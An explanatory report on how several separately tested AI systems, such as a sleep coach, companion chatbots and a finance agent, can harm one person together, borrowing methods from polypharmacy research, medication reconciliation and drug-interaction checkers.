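# Evaluating the Combined Effects of Several AI Systems on One Person

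## Why separately tested AI systems can harm one person together

Many people now use several AI systems in the same week, and organisations apply others to them that they never chose. An AI system here means one separately supplied product or model that advises, accompanies, steers, acts for or decides about a person, such as a chat assistant, companion app, video recommender, shopping agent or bank's credit model. Developers and researchers usually test these products one at a time. The combined effect of all the systems acting on a person can differ from anything those tests show. Doctors have dealt with a similar problem for decades in patients who take many drugs.

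Two products that are each acceptable can do damage together. The example user, a fictional person with six AI systems, sleeps about six hours a night and installs a sleep coach to improve on that. The coach uses two standard techniques. It advises anyone who lies awake for twenty minutes to get up and do something quiet until sleepy, and after a run of poor nights it shortens the planned time in bed so that tiredness builds up and sleep becomes more solid. The user also has a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend, and used to spend half an hour on it after dinner. Now the user follows the coach's advice and gets up at one in the morning, opens the companion because it is the nearest quiet thing to do, and chats until three. The coach records a bad night and shortens the time in bed again. A month later the user sleeps about four and a half hours a night and falls asleep while driving.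 Neither product would have caused this alone, because without the companion the user would have read a few pages and gone back to bed, and without the coach the chats would have stayed after dinner.

### The product as the unit of testing

Each of these products could pass an honest test. The coach's developer would measure sleep in volunteers, few of whom have a companion app. The companion's developer would check that the conversations are kind and that the chatbot responds properly to talk of self-harm, but neither developer would test the two products together.

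Most evaluations test a single product or something smaller. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, note that auditors mostly examine a foundation model (the large general model on which other products run) by itself or treat a finished application as a black box. They focus on the supply chain inside one service. In their example, an employee writes to a company's mental health chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. One component retrieves recent messages about deadlines, another classifies the situation as a crisis, and a moment of stress leads to a formal report. The company that deployed that chatbot could, with effort, inspect the chain, whereas nobody deployed the sleep coach and the companion together.

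*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of AI ethics measures, found that most of them cover an isolated component, usually the model or its outputs. It found no case in which anyone had traced a component-level measurement to a harm that users experienced.

Even research that tracks harm to individual people tends to recruit users of a single product. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a chatbot service popular for companionship, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It concluded that sustained companionship predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. Over a year, someone could start or stop using several other AI systems, and a study that doesn't record those systems cannot separate their effects from the product's.

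### Polypharmacy, drug interactions and cascades

Doctors call the use of several medicines by one patient polypharmacy. The usual threshold is five medicines, but *What is polypharmacy?* (Masnoon, Shakib and colleagues, 2017) collected 138 definitions of the word and related terms from 110 articles, with thresholds ranging from two to eleven. About two in five Americans over 65 regularly take at least five medicines, according to Cleveland Clinic's *Polypharmacy*.

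The World Health Organization's technical report *Medication Safety in Polypharmacy* (2019) opens with the case of "Mrs Poly", a 65-year-old who had a heart attack five years earlier. She was taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta blocker for her heart. Her clinic added diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for muscle pain from farm work. Three weeks later she had a bleeding ulcer. Aspirin and diclofenac can each make the stomach bleed, yet nobody had reviewed the two together or added a drug to protect her stomach. Her doctor stopped the diclofenac, but the pharmacy dispensed it again. Her son advised her to take everything supplied, and a week later she was back in hospital.

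A drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect of another. In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug alters how much of the other reaches its target. *New Personalized Medicine Model for Medication Management* explains that antacids, for example, make the stomach less acidic and so change the uptake of medicines that need acid to dissolve. In a pharmacodynamic interaction, two drugs act on the same bodily function. Opioid painkillers and benzodiazepine sedatives both depress the nervous system, and together they sharply raise the risk that breathing slows. *Molecular Aspects of Geriatric Pharmacotherapy* gives this pair as an example of a combined effect greater than the sum of the separate effects. Two drugs can also have opposing effects. Anti-inflammatory painkillers make the body retain sodium and narrow the blood vessels, which according to *Advancing drug-drug interactions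 research* can weaken the blood pressure effect of beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. Mrs Poly took a beta blocker and an ACE inhibitor, so diclofenac may have weakened both, as well as adding to the risk from her aspirin.

Both mechanisms have plausible AI counterparts. An assistant that summarises a person's email may leave out a warning from the bank's fraud system, making the warning less likely to reach them. The example user's sleep coach increased the user's exposure to the companion by getting the user up at one, and both products affected the user's sleep.

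A prescribing cascade begins when a doctor mistakes a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribes a second drug to treat it. Two geriatricians coined the term in 1995. *Reducing prescribing cascades* (Tejani and Perry, 2025) describes a 70-year-old woman who takes 14 prescription drugs and four supplements. She takes diltiazem for her heart and blood pressure, and it can make the legs swell, which may be why she also takes a diuretic. Her antidepressant can cause insomnia and agitation, which may be why she takes three of her other drugs. In one suspected loop, her stomach-acid drug impairs the absorption of iron, so she takes iron, which causes indigestion, for which doctors prescribe the stomach-acid drug.

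Cascades affect a minority of patients. *Appropriateness over Numbers* (Pstrągowski, Hachlica and Izbicki, 2026) cites a study of 1.2 million people starting a related type of blood pressure drug, in which an estimated 1.4% went through the swelling-to-diuretic cascade within a year. Some prescribers add the diuretic knowingly. The advice for catching the other cases is to ask, before treating any new symptom, whether a drug the patient already takes could be causing it. Almost the same question applies to AI. A person who installs a focus app because an assistant's notifications have disrupted their concentration has started a similar cascade.

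The remedy is deprescribing, the planned and supervised reduction or stopping of medicines whose harm may outweigh their benefit. *A Narrative Review of Medication Optimisation in Older Adults with Polypharmacy* cautions against equating it with taking fewer medicines, because the aim includes keeping those that still help and because stopping a medicine can also cause harm. Mrs Poly's second admission resulted from failed deprescribing. The decision was right, but it never reached the pharmacy, and nobody made sure she understood it.

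### When several are better than one

Taking many drugs at once, known as polypharmacy, is often appropriate. After a heart attack, preventing another takes at least four classes of drug, according to NHS Scotland's *What is polypharmacy and why is it important*. The same source sets four conditions for appropriate polypharmacy: every drug serves a goal that the patient has accepted; the drugs are achieving those goals or have a reasonable chance of doing so; the prescriber has kept the risk of side effects as low as possible; and the patient is willing and able to take everything as intended. Only seven of the 110 articles that Masnoon and colleagues reviewed distinguished between appropriate and inappropriate polypharmacy.

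A combination of drugs can also treat one condition better than the best single drug. *Pooled randomised QUARTET trials assessing effectiveness of a single pill for hypertension* (Marschner, Huffman and colleagues, 2025) combined two trials with a total of 653 participants. One group took a pill containing four blood pressure drugs, each at a quarter of the usual dose, and the other took one drug at the usual dose. After 12 weeks, systolic pressure (the upper of the two readings) was 6.5 mm Hg lower in the four-drug group, and doctors had increased treatment for 7.8% of that group and 27.7% of the other. Nine people on four drugs and three on one drug had serious adverse events, a difference that could be due to chance. Judging the groups by the number of medicines they took would make the four-drug group look worse off, even though its blood pressure was better.

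The number of drugs a person takes is loosely correlated with harm, but sicker people take more drugs, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the illness. Pstrągowski and colleagues report mixed findings. In one large cohort, the link between polypharmacy and non-cancer deaths disappeared once researchers accounted for chronic disease. In Korean and Danish data, the link remained after adjustment, with mortality about 3% higher for each additional drug. Counting AI systems will raise the same difficulty, because lonely or overworked people may install more of them and would fare worse anyway.

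A second AI system may be a safeguard. In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied ten people who used several chat models, four of whom used one model to check another's answers. The study did not measure how often these checks caught an error, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

### Sums, interactions and shared failures

Harm from a combination can arise in three ways, and a method that detects one may miss the others.

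In a simple sum, each system has a small effect and the effects add up. Older patients often take an antidepressant, a bladder drug and an antihistamine, each of which slightly blocks the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Together, they can cause confusion and constipation. Pharmacologists often class this as an interaction too, although none of the drugs needs to change what another does. Ten apps that each send three notifications a day likewise produce thirty interruptions a day.

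An interaction is the difference between the combined effect and what the separate effects predict. Suppose that the companion alone reduces the example user's sleep by 15 minutes a night, and the coach alone, in its strict early weeks, reduces it by 20. The predicted loss from adding these is 35 minutes. If the user loses 95 minutes when using both, the interaction is the extra 60. This figure depends on the no-interaction baseline, which is the rule used to calculate the expected total. For some harms, multiplying risks is a better rule than adding minutes.

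A shared failure happens when several systems fail from the same cause without affecting one another. Foundation models make this likely because many services build on the same few. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that people may draft text, look things up and seek advice through the same underlying model, sometimes during a single task. Suppose two chat products each miss one worrying message in ten. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same message one time in a hundred. If both run on one model and miss the same messages, both will miss one in ten, and the second product adds nothing as a check.

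The remedy depends on how the harm arises. If it adds up across apps, as with notifications, removing almost any of them reduces the total. Harm from an interaction between two systems requires separating that particular pair. A failure that systems share persists until one of them runs on different underlying technology.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks

*Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants often compared AI with drug development. The paper warns against pressing the analogy too far, because AI systems change through software updates, retraining, shifts in data and adaptation to their surroundings. It concludes that these changes make trials harder to design and interpret, not that trials are useless. The problem is greater for combinations. A warning about taking aspirin with diclofenac keeps its value because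 both molecules are the same as they were thirty years ago, but a finding about two AI products holds for the versions tested, and either supplier may replace its version at any time.

An update can itself hurt a user. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of companion-like behaviour in language models, cites an analysis that documented grief in an online community for people with AI partners when one model version replaced another.

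Models also adapt to the individual. A software developer in the study by Pyo and colleagues used ChatGPT for both emotional support and work reports because "it already knows what I mean". Two people using the same product may therefore receive rather different interventions. A companion that learns when its user is awake could start sending messages at one in the morning, which would make the example user's problem worse without any change to the sleep coach.

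A person can carry information from one AI system to another. One study participant would paste Claude's answer into ChatGPT and ask for its opinion, hoping to provoke a debate between the two. Another moved text from ChatGPT to Gemini for supporting evidence, then back to ChatGPT to judge that evidence. An error can spread in the same way, and it may look better supported each time it is passed on. Drugs can also interact within one person, but they don't pass information to each other.

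Usually nobody prescribes the combination of AI systems a person uses. The people in this study chose their models by first impressions, friends' recommendations, expert posts on LinkedIn, benchmark scores and price. Other systems are chosen for them, for example by a bank or an employer. No shared record covers all of these systems, and the chat services keep separate histories. Medical records also have large gaps, but they give a pharmacist a list to start from. Pstrągowski and colleagues cite a cohort of more than 15,000 older adults in Australia and the United States, of whom 66.2% had used a supplement or complementary medicine in the past month. Dispensing data do not record such purchases.

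### Direct evidence so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tracked all the AI systems one person uses and measured the harm. The nearest precedent, *EyePhy* (Munir, Ahmed and Stankovic, 2015), predates today's models and examines what happens when independently built health apps affect the same person's body. Kelly (2015), in *When health apps offer conflicting advice*, reports Stankovic's example of one app recommending a medicine while another recommends exercise that is unsafe for anyone taking it.

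The researchers designed 20 apps themselves, because real ones mostly offered tips, and ran 12 of them through a simulator of human physiology with over 7,800 variables. They counted a conflict when two apps pushed a vital sign in opposite directions, or pushed it in the same direction and out of its normal range. Two apps drawn at random conflicted 7% of the time. The chance of at least one conflict was 62% among five apps and 99% among ten.

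Much of that rise comes from the growing number of pairs. Two apps form one pair, five form ten and ten form 45. If each pair had an independent 7% chance of conflict, the chance of at least one conflict would be 52% with five apps and 96% with ten. The result also depends on which variables are measured, since adding five kidney variables raised the two-app figure from 7% to 34%. It probably overstates the danger to a real user, because the set included one app that treats low blood pressure and others that treat high blood pressure, which few people would install together, and because opposing effects on the body are not always harmful. The simulation supports the claim that separately designed products can conflict in one person, but it doesn't provide a rate for AI systems.

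The closest study of real people using current systems is by Pyo and colleagues. Ten participants aged 23 to 29 kept diaries for four days, making 129 entries about which chat model they had used and why. All ten had a main model and turned to others as needed. The diaries covered chat assistants but left out recommenders, companion apps and systems that make decisions about people, and the researchers were studying coordination rather than harm. Four days is also too short to observe something like the example user's month of lost sleep.

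## Listing the systems that act on a person

An evaluator needs to know which AI systems act on a person before examining their combined effects. Medicine has two standard procedures for finding out what a patient takes, medication reconciliation and the "brown bag" review, and both adapt fairly well to AI systems.

### How medicine makes the list

Medication reconciliation means comparing what a patient takes with what the records show, and settling every difference. Staff do it mainly when a patient enters hospital, changes ward or goes home. A pharmacist or nurse first compiles the fullest possible list of current medicines, with the dose and timing of each, from at least two sources, such as the patient, the family doctor's record and the pharmacy's dispensing record. They compare this list with the hospital's orders and look for omissions, duplicates and doses that differ. The prescriber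 then corrects any unintended differences and writes down the reason for any deliberate ones. Finally, staff send the agreed list to the patient, the family doctor and the pharmacy. This last step failed for Mrs Poly, whose pharmacy went on dispensing the diclofenac that her doctor had stopped.

In a brown bag review, the clinic asks the patient to put everything they take into a bag and bring it in, including creams, inhalers, vitamins and anything bought without a prescription. A pharmacist or doctor takes out each item and asks what it is for and how the patient really takes it. Together they set aside anything out of date, look for the same drug under two brand names, and write a new list. The method picks up supplements and other purchases that dispensing data miss, but patients bring only what they think of as medicine.

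The work is slow even with official records to start from. In *Developing an AI-Assisted Tool That Identifies Patients With Multimorbidity and Complex Polypharmacy*, Abuzour, Wilson and colleagues spoke to 26 professionals and 13 patients in the United Kingdom about structured medication reviews, in which a clinician and a patient go through all the patient's medicines together. The professionals said that gathering and interpreting each patient's information beforehand took a long time. Participants suggested several improvements, including a timeline of the patient's medical history. A list of AI systems needs dates for the same reason, since a harm that began in November may have been caused by something that changed that month.

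### What to record about each AI system

The AI inventory proposed here borrows from both procedures, but nobody appears to have tested such an inventory. The person brings their phone and computer, and a helper goes through installed apps, paid subscriptions, browser extensions and the services connected to email, calendar and bank accounts. For each AI system, the helper asks the brown bag questions: what is it for, and how do you really use it? They then compare the answers with the usage records on the devices and settle any differences. The person can keep the list at first, although someone else may eventually need to be responsible for it.

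Each entry lists the system's name, its purpose, who chose it, how much time the person spends on it per day, what it can do without asking, what data it holds, and when it last changed.

Each system's name in the list should include the underlying model if the supplier discloses it, because two brands that run on the same model may fail together. Many apps have no label that identifies their model.

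The user has to say what they use each system for, because the type of product is a poor guide. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February and found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Only 3% used Character.ai, the one companion-style product on its list, so much of the emotional support probably comes from general assistants.

Recording who chose a system helps show whether the person is free to stop using it. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults in March for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Of the 373 who had used AI for work, 33% used a service their employer provided or paid for, and another 11% used both an employer's service and their own.

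The inventory records time per day in place of a drug's dose, but time is a poorer measure of exposure because twenty minutes with a companion app may be small talk or a crisis. Time per day also doesn't capture what a system does while the user is doing something else. A finance agent can empty an account on a day when its user never opens the app, so the inventory also records what each system can do without the user's approval. In the Ipsos survey, 9% of people who had used AI in the past week had at some point used a system that completed tasks autonomously.

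The entry for data covers both what a system remembers and what it has permission to read. Stored history can also keep a person using a product. In the diary study by Pyo and colleagues, four of the ten participants sometimes stayed with a familiar model because rebuilding their background in another one was too much trouble. One of them, a wildlife photographer, said "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds".

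The date of the last change is the hardest entry to fill in. An app store shows when the supplier last updated the app, but the supplier can replace the model on its own servers without updating the app. The inventory can only record the last known change, so the person should review it after any major release and whenever a new problem appears.

### Systems people do not notice

A person asked to list AI systems without prompts will probably write down chatbots. When Pew asked what type of AI first came to mind, 29% of adults named chatbots, 3% search engines and 2% social media. This suggests that an inventory needs prompts, although respondents gave only their first thought and may be aware of other systems.

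AI search summaries are the clearest case. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, 30% said they did not, and 10% were unsure. Only 49% said they used a chatbot, so at least 11% of adults read AI summaries without counting themselves as chatbot users.

Few people seem to count reading these summaries as using an AI product. Ipsos asked people who reported using Gemini, Google's AI model, how they had come across it, and let them choose more than one answer. Of these users, 47% had seen a summary in ordinary Google results, 39% had opened the Gemini site or app, and 32% had used Gemini inside another Google product, such as Gmail. Since 21% of adults reported using Gemini in the past week, about 10% of adults counted a search summary as Gemini use. That is far below Pew's 60%, though Pew set no time limit and asked about all search engines.

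A good way to identify recommender systems is to ask where the person scrolls and what chooses the next item. Smart devices also belong on the list if they learn or act on their own. Pew found that 18% of adults had a doorbell with AI features and 11% had a thermostat with AI features.

Hiring and credit screens leave nothing on the person's phone, so the helper has to ask whether the person has applied for a job, a loan, a tenancy or insurance in the past year. For each application, the helper lists a possible system and marks it unconfirmed until the organisation answers. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, but it need not mention that a model produced the score. European data protection law gives people a right to ask whether an organisation made a fully automated decision with serious consequences for them. Even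 so, this part of the inventory will usually have gaps.

### How many systems people use

National surveys come closest to a count, and they mostly cover chatbots. The table compares the two US surveys.

| Service | Pew Research Center, February 2026: "ever use" | Ipsos, March 2026: used in the past week |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% |
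| Grok | 8% | 5% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% |
| Character.ai | 3% | 1% |
| Perplexity, DeepSeek and others | not asked | 5% |
| Sum of the shares | 116% | 85% |
| Used any | 49% | 50% |
| Average per user | about 2.4 | about 1.7 |

The shares in the Pew column add up to 116%, so 100 adults use 116 chatbots between them. About 49 of those 100 adults use any chatbot, which works out to roughly 2.4 chatbots per user.

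This average is rough. Pew asked everyone about ChatGPT, but it asked only half the sample about Claude, Copilot and Character.ai, and the other half about Gemini, Meta AI and Grok. The shares can still be added because each half represents all adults, but no respondent answered about all seven chatbots, so the survey cannot show how many people use two or more. The average would be 2.4 if 60% of users had two chatbots and 40% had three, but also if 65% had one and 35% had five. In the first case, every user has more than one chatbot. In the second, only about a third do, but each of them has ten possible pairs instead of one or three. Some respondents may also have said that they don't use chatbots and then ticked Meta AI because it is part of WhatsApp, which would make the true average lower. Including chatbots that Pew left out would make it higher.

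Younger adults use more chatbots on average. Adding up the columns in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives about 1.5 chatbots per adult under 50, 1.0 per adult aged 50 to 64, and 0.55 per adult aged 65 or older, including those who use none. Lists of medicines, by contrast, are longest for older people.

The Ipsos average is lower mainly because it covers only the past week rather than any use. The share who used any AI in the past week (50%) is slightly higher than the share who ever use a chatbot (49%). Sampling error could explain a gap that small, but one would expect the weekly figure to be clearly lower. The wording probably matters, since Ipsos asked about "AI services" and some people included search summaries.

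Ipsos showed every respondent the full list of services, and Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) includes the individual answers as a download. Researchers can therefore count how many people used two, three or more services in the same week, which they cannot do with the Pew data. In October, Epoch AI began repeating its core questions monthly, with slightly different wording from March.

The spring figures are probably already too low. SSRS's *Weekly AI usage up 36 million Americans in three months* (2026) puts weekly use at 52% of adults in February and 65% in May. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (2026) reports that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. Neither figure shows whether each user now uses more systems or the same ones more often.

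Studies of enthusiasts produce higher counts. In *LLMartini* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 93% of 383 questionnaire respondents, whose average age was 24, used two or more models. The four most popular were DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Doubao and Gemini. Pew's list has neither DeepSeek nor Doubao, so an inventory form written for one country may miss the main systems in another.

The four-day diary study by Pyo and colleagues, at the South Korean university KAIST, gives the most detail about individuals. Its ten participants wrote 129 entries, about three per person per day, which also cover what they asked, how satisfied they were and how they felt. Each participant then gave an interview of about 34 minutes. At the start, participants named an average of 3.4 models and other AI services each. A designer who also used image tools named the most, six.

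These numbers are weak evidence about the general public, because the researchers recruited only people who regularly used at least two models and had experience of combining them. All ten were in their twenties, and six were graduate students. The study is more useful as a guide to what to ask when compiling an inventory, since an entry such as "Gemini, for work" would miss much of how the participants used their models. Four relied on one main model for both work and private life, three had a main model only for work, and three had a different main model for each. One participant switched between a fast and a slow mode inside Gemini, depending on the task.

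### Memory, device logs and donated data

All of these counts rely on self-reports, and people are poor at reporting their own use of technology. Indeemo's *Why nobody can tell you how they use AI* summarises the main evidence, a 2021 meta-analysis by Parry and colleagues that used 106 effect sizes to compare people's logged use of digital media with their own accounts of it. For amount of use, the pooled correlation was about 0.38, so self-reports accounted for only about 14% of the variation in logged use. The analysis predates ChatGPT and covers digital media in general, but there is no obvious reason for people to remember chatbot sessions better than phone use.

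Indeemo also cites an earlier study by Scharkow, which found that the errors were systematic, so a larger survey would not average them out as it would random errors. Broad answer categories are another problem. In the Ipsos survey, 62% of AI users described their use on their heaviest day of the week as "a little", which cannot be converted into minutes.

Logs avoid errors of memory but are incomplete. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* reports on a study of more than 14 million website visits, in which AI sites made up less than 1% of most people's browsing. Website records miss phone apps, where much of AI use now takes place. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) gives an average of 17 minutes a day in the ChatGPT app and 11 in the Gemini app in November 2025, while ChatGPT's web traffic was flat. A phone's screen-time record covers apps, but it cannot separate a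 video feed from private messages in the same app, and it shows almost nothing for an agent that works in the background.

In data donation, people request their own records from a service and pass them to researchers. Bielefeld University's *WhatsApp data show we often deceive ourselves* (2026) describes a platform that takes response times and message lengths from WhatsApp, without the content, and shows donors how their behaviour compares with their impression of it. People who believed that they replied too slowly, or always wrote more than everyone else, were often wrong. Chat histories from AI services could similarly show when and for how long someone talks to an AI companion. But each service can export only its own records, so someone has to align the timestamps across exports. People who agree to share intimate conversations may also differ from those who refuse.

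A sensible compromise for one person's inventory is to take the minutes of use from the device log, ask the person what they used each system for, and ask about any large difference between the log and their own estimate of that time.

### The example user's inventory

The example user lists the AI systems that act on them on 1 December 2026, a month after installing the sleep coach. From memory, the user estimates that they spend half an hour a day on companion A, which was their old habit after dinner. The phone's log shows two hours a day, nearly all of it after 1 a.m. The two companion apps come from different suppliers, and neither supplier discloses which model its app uses.

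The details in the table are invented, and the minutes are daily averages from the log for the past week. They add up to four and a half hours. A real list would usually be longer, with entries for search summaries and perhaps the bank's credit model.

| System | Purpose | Who chose it | Minutes per day | Can do without asking | Data it holds | Last known change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Work reports, email summaries, everyday questions | Employer | 40 | Read and summarise email | Work email, calendar, chat history | 18 November: new model |
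| Companion A | Friendship, talking through the day | User | 120 | Send one notification a day | Two years of personal conversations | 14 August: longer memory |
| Companion B | Company on the way to work | User, after seeing an advert | 20 | Send notifications at any hour | Voice recordings, mood ratings | Unknown |
| Sleep coach | Longer and more solid sleep | User | 10 | Shorten the planned time in bed | Sleep times, heart rate | 24 November: shorter time in bed |
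| Video feed | Entertainment | Came with the video app | 75 | Choose and play the next video | Viewing history, location | Unknown |
| Finance agent | Paying bills, building savings | Bank offered it, user accepted | 5 | Pay bills, move up to $200 a day between accounts | Income, spending, debts | 3 October: higher transfer limit |

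## Screening combinations for likely conflicts

The example user's six AI systems form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three. Each system can be on or off, which gives 64 possible combinations, including the one with everything off. Ten systems form 45 pairs, 120 groups of three and 1,024 combinations. Trying all 64 combinations for two weeks each would take the example user almost two and a half years, and several suppliers would have changed their products by then. An evaluator therefore needs a quick way to pick the few combinations worth testing.

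The same arithmetic applies to medicines. In *The rising tide of polypharmacy and drug-drug interactions*, Guthrie, Makubate and colleagues (2015) analysed the medicines that pharmacies dispensed to 311,881 adults in Tayside, Scotland, over 84 days in 2010. They counted a potentially serious interaction whenever someone received two drugs that, according to the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard UK reference on medicines, doctors should avoid combining or combine only with caution and monitoring.

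| Drugs dispensed | People with at least one potentially serious interaction |
|---|---|
| 2–4 | 10.9% |
| 5–9 | 40.0% |
| 10–14 | 65.9% |
| 15 or more | 80.8% |

These figures count risky pairs, and most such pairs cause no harm. The rate also rises more slowly than the number of pairs would suggest. Three drugs form 3 pairs and 15 drugs form 105. If every pair had the same independent chance of being on the BNF's list, a rate of 10.9% at three drugs would imply 98% at 15. Doctors who avoid known bad pairs may explain part of the gap. It is probably also because the interactions cluster around certain drugs. Of the people with at least one interaction, 84% had one that involved a heart or circulation drug. A screen for AI systems should likewise look for a single system that appears in many of the risky pairs.

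### How a drug interaction checker works

An interaction checker is software that compares a patient's medicines with an expert-compiled list of drug pairs. According to Pharmaceutical Press' *How to use drug monographs to safely prescribe drugs in combination* (2026), the BNF gives each pair's effect, a recommended action, the likely severity if nobody acts, and the strength of the evidence. The University of Liverpool's *Making combinations of medicines safer and better* describes tools for HIV, liver disease and COVID-19 that cover over 100,000 pairs, with a recommendation for each.

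The severity grade usually determines how forcefully the software warns the doctor. In Janusmed, the Swedish national database, a B means that the interaction's importance is uncertain or varies. A C means that doctors can manage the interaction by changing a dose or having the patient take the drugs at different times, and a D means that they should avoid the combination. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, and omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid. Omeprazole can weaken clopidogrel, so Janusmed grades the pair C, and doctors usually switch the patient to a different stomach drug.

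Some BNF interaction warnings are based on reasoning alone. If two drugs both lower blood pressure, the BNF may warn that together they could lower it too far, even if no one has studied the pair. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service notes that the BNF gives no severity or evidence grade for interactions of this type. Warnings about nearly every pair of AI systems would also start from reasoning alone, since an evaluator can work out what each product does but has few records of people harmed by the combination.

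Even with decades of evidence, the experts who compile lists of drug interactions disagree. In *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) looked up six common antidepressants in five popular checkers. Depending on the antidepressant, all five agreed on only 12% to 20% of the drugs that at least one flagged. Of the 565 sertraline interactions that at least one checker rated as severe, only six received that rating from all five.

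### A table of mechanisms for AI systems

No list of conflicting combinations appears to exist for AI systems, and a list of named products would go out of date whenever a supplier updated one. A list of the mechanisms that cause conflicts would last longer. The examples in this table are invented.

| Mechanism | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Do both systems do the same job? | Two budgeting apps each move $50 a week into savings, and the rent payment fails. |
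| Opposed goals | Does one try to increase what the other tries to reduce? | A running coach sets longer runs while a physiotherapy app tells the user to rest a sore knee. |
| Altered input | Does one write, filter or summarise what the other reads? | A translation app turns "crushing pain" into "discomfort", and the user pastes the result into a symptom checker. |
| Competition for time or money | Do both draw on the same hours or the same account? | A language tutor and a meditation app both claim the half hour before work, and the user stops eating breakfast. |
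| Cascade | Did the person add one to fix a problem that the other caused? | A news feed makes someone anxious, so they install a calming chatbot and keep the feed. |

One pair of systems can fit several rows. The example user's chats with companion A after one in the morning take time from sleep, and they also alter the sleep data that the coach uses to set the next night's schedule. Duplication includes two chatbots that repeat the same mistake and so seem to confirm it. Altered input includes predictive models that interfere with each other's data.

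### EyePhy and the simulated body

EyePhy, Munir and colleagues' 2015 system for health apps, appears to be the earliest direct attempt to automate this kind of screening. Each app's developer declares what the app does to the body, such as giving 10 mg of a drug, and whether this raises or lowers any of five vital signs: temperature, heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood glucose. When someone installs a new app, EyePhy compares its declarations with those of the apps already on the phone. It also runs the body simulator three hours ahead and warns the user of any conflict. A doctor can add other variables, but EyePhy counts only opposite effects on these as conflicts, because their normal ranges are mostly unknown.

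The researchers used two drugs to show why vital signs are not enough to screen for conflicts. They gave a simulated man digoxin, a heart drug, after breakfast, and in a separate run gave him spironolactone, which removes excess fluid. Digoxin raised his blood pressure and slowed his heart, while spironolactone had little effect on either, so the vital signs they examined showed no conflict. But digoxin increased the blood flow to his kidneys and spironolactone reduced it. It is unclear whether this matters to a patient, since the paper lists heart failure as a use for both drugs and a doctor might want someone to take them together.

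Developers could not realistically declare every effect of this kind. The researchers simulated five interventions and counted how many variables each one changed by more than a given percentage at any minute during a three-hour period.

| Intervention | Changed by over 1% | Changed by over 5% | Changed by over 250% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digoxin | 1,670 | 545 | 208 |
| Furosemide (removes fluid) | 2,588 | 1,412 | 289 |
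| Midodrine (raises blood pressure) | 2,137 | 1,370 | 219 |
| Spironolactone | 1,098 | 564 | 211 |
| Cycling for 30 minutes | 3,010 | 2,571 | 727 |

Interventions have so many effects that almost any two would conflict on some variable, as the researchers acknowledge, so someone has to choose which variables to watch. Among five randomly chosen apps, adding five heart variables to the vital signs raised the chance of at least one conflict from 62% to 75%. Five liver variables raised it to 88%, and five kidney variables to 98%.

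EyePhy also checks each intervention when an app requests it. An app can submit several options in order of preference, and EyePhy allows the first that causes no conflict. The researchers simulated one day with 12 apps. Using vital signs alone, EyePhy found conflicts in 7 of 17 requests. With the kidney variables added, it found conflicts in 11 of 19 requests but resolved two of them by allowing half the daily dose instead of the full dose.

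Some of these conflicts look harmless. At seven in the morning, one app requested an insulin injection before breakfast and another requested a one-degree Fahrenheit drop in room temperature. The kidney version reported a conflict over carbon dioxide pressure in the kidney. Blocking a request can also do harm. At ten in the morning, every version blocked midodrine, a drug that a patient with dangerously low blood pressure would need. The researchers used no human subjects, because the combinations might have been unsafe, and they did not check whether the conflicts would have hurt anyone.

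### Finding conflicts in written advice

Many AI systems affect people mainly through words. *Preclude* (Preum, Mondol and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that looks for conflicts in written health advice. The program breaks each piece of advice into parts, including the action, its object, the amount, any condition or time limit, and the effect. It then finds pairs of advice about the same object, using reference databases to identify kale, for example, as a cruciferous vegetable. If one piece encourages what the other discourages, the program reports a conflict. For example, advice to eat leafy greens conflicts with a warning about them for people who take the blood thinner Coumadin.

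The program also reports when a conflict applies only to some people or some forms of a food. One source in the study limited caffeine to 200 mg a day during pregnancy, while another called 400 mg safe for most healthy adults. Both can be right, and the difference matters only to someone who is pregnant.

The researchers collected 1,156 pieces of advice from health apps and websites, wrote their rules using 380 of them and tested the program on the rest. For direct conflicts, its accuracy was 90%, against 60% for the better version of an earlier method. It found 93% of the real conflicts, and 85% of the conflicts it reported were real. The test was easier than everyday use, because annotators labelled only pairs that shared a topic and already looked suspicious, and about three-quarters of these did conflict. Real conflicts would be much rarer among ordinary pairs of advice, so a larger share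 of the warnings would be false.

People without medical training did poorly at the same task. Twenty-four volunteers, nearly all of them engineering graduate students, judged ten pairs of advice, and their average error rate was 38%. Nine of the ten pairs conflicted, so a volunteer who answered "conflict" every time would have had an error rate of 10%.

*Preclude* does not cover effects that add up. The paper's example is a daily run and an asthma inhaler, which both raise the heart rate although the advice to use one does not contradict the advice to use the other. *Preclude* would not detect the example user's problem for the same reason, since the sleep coach's text recommending a quiet activity does not conflict with the companion's text offering a conversation.

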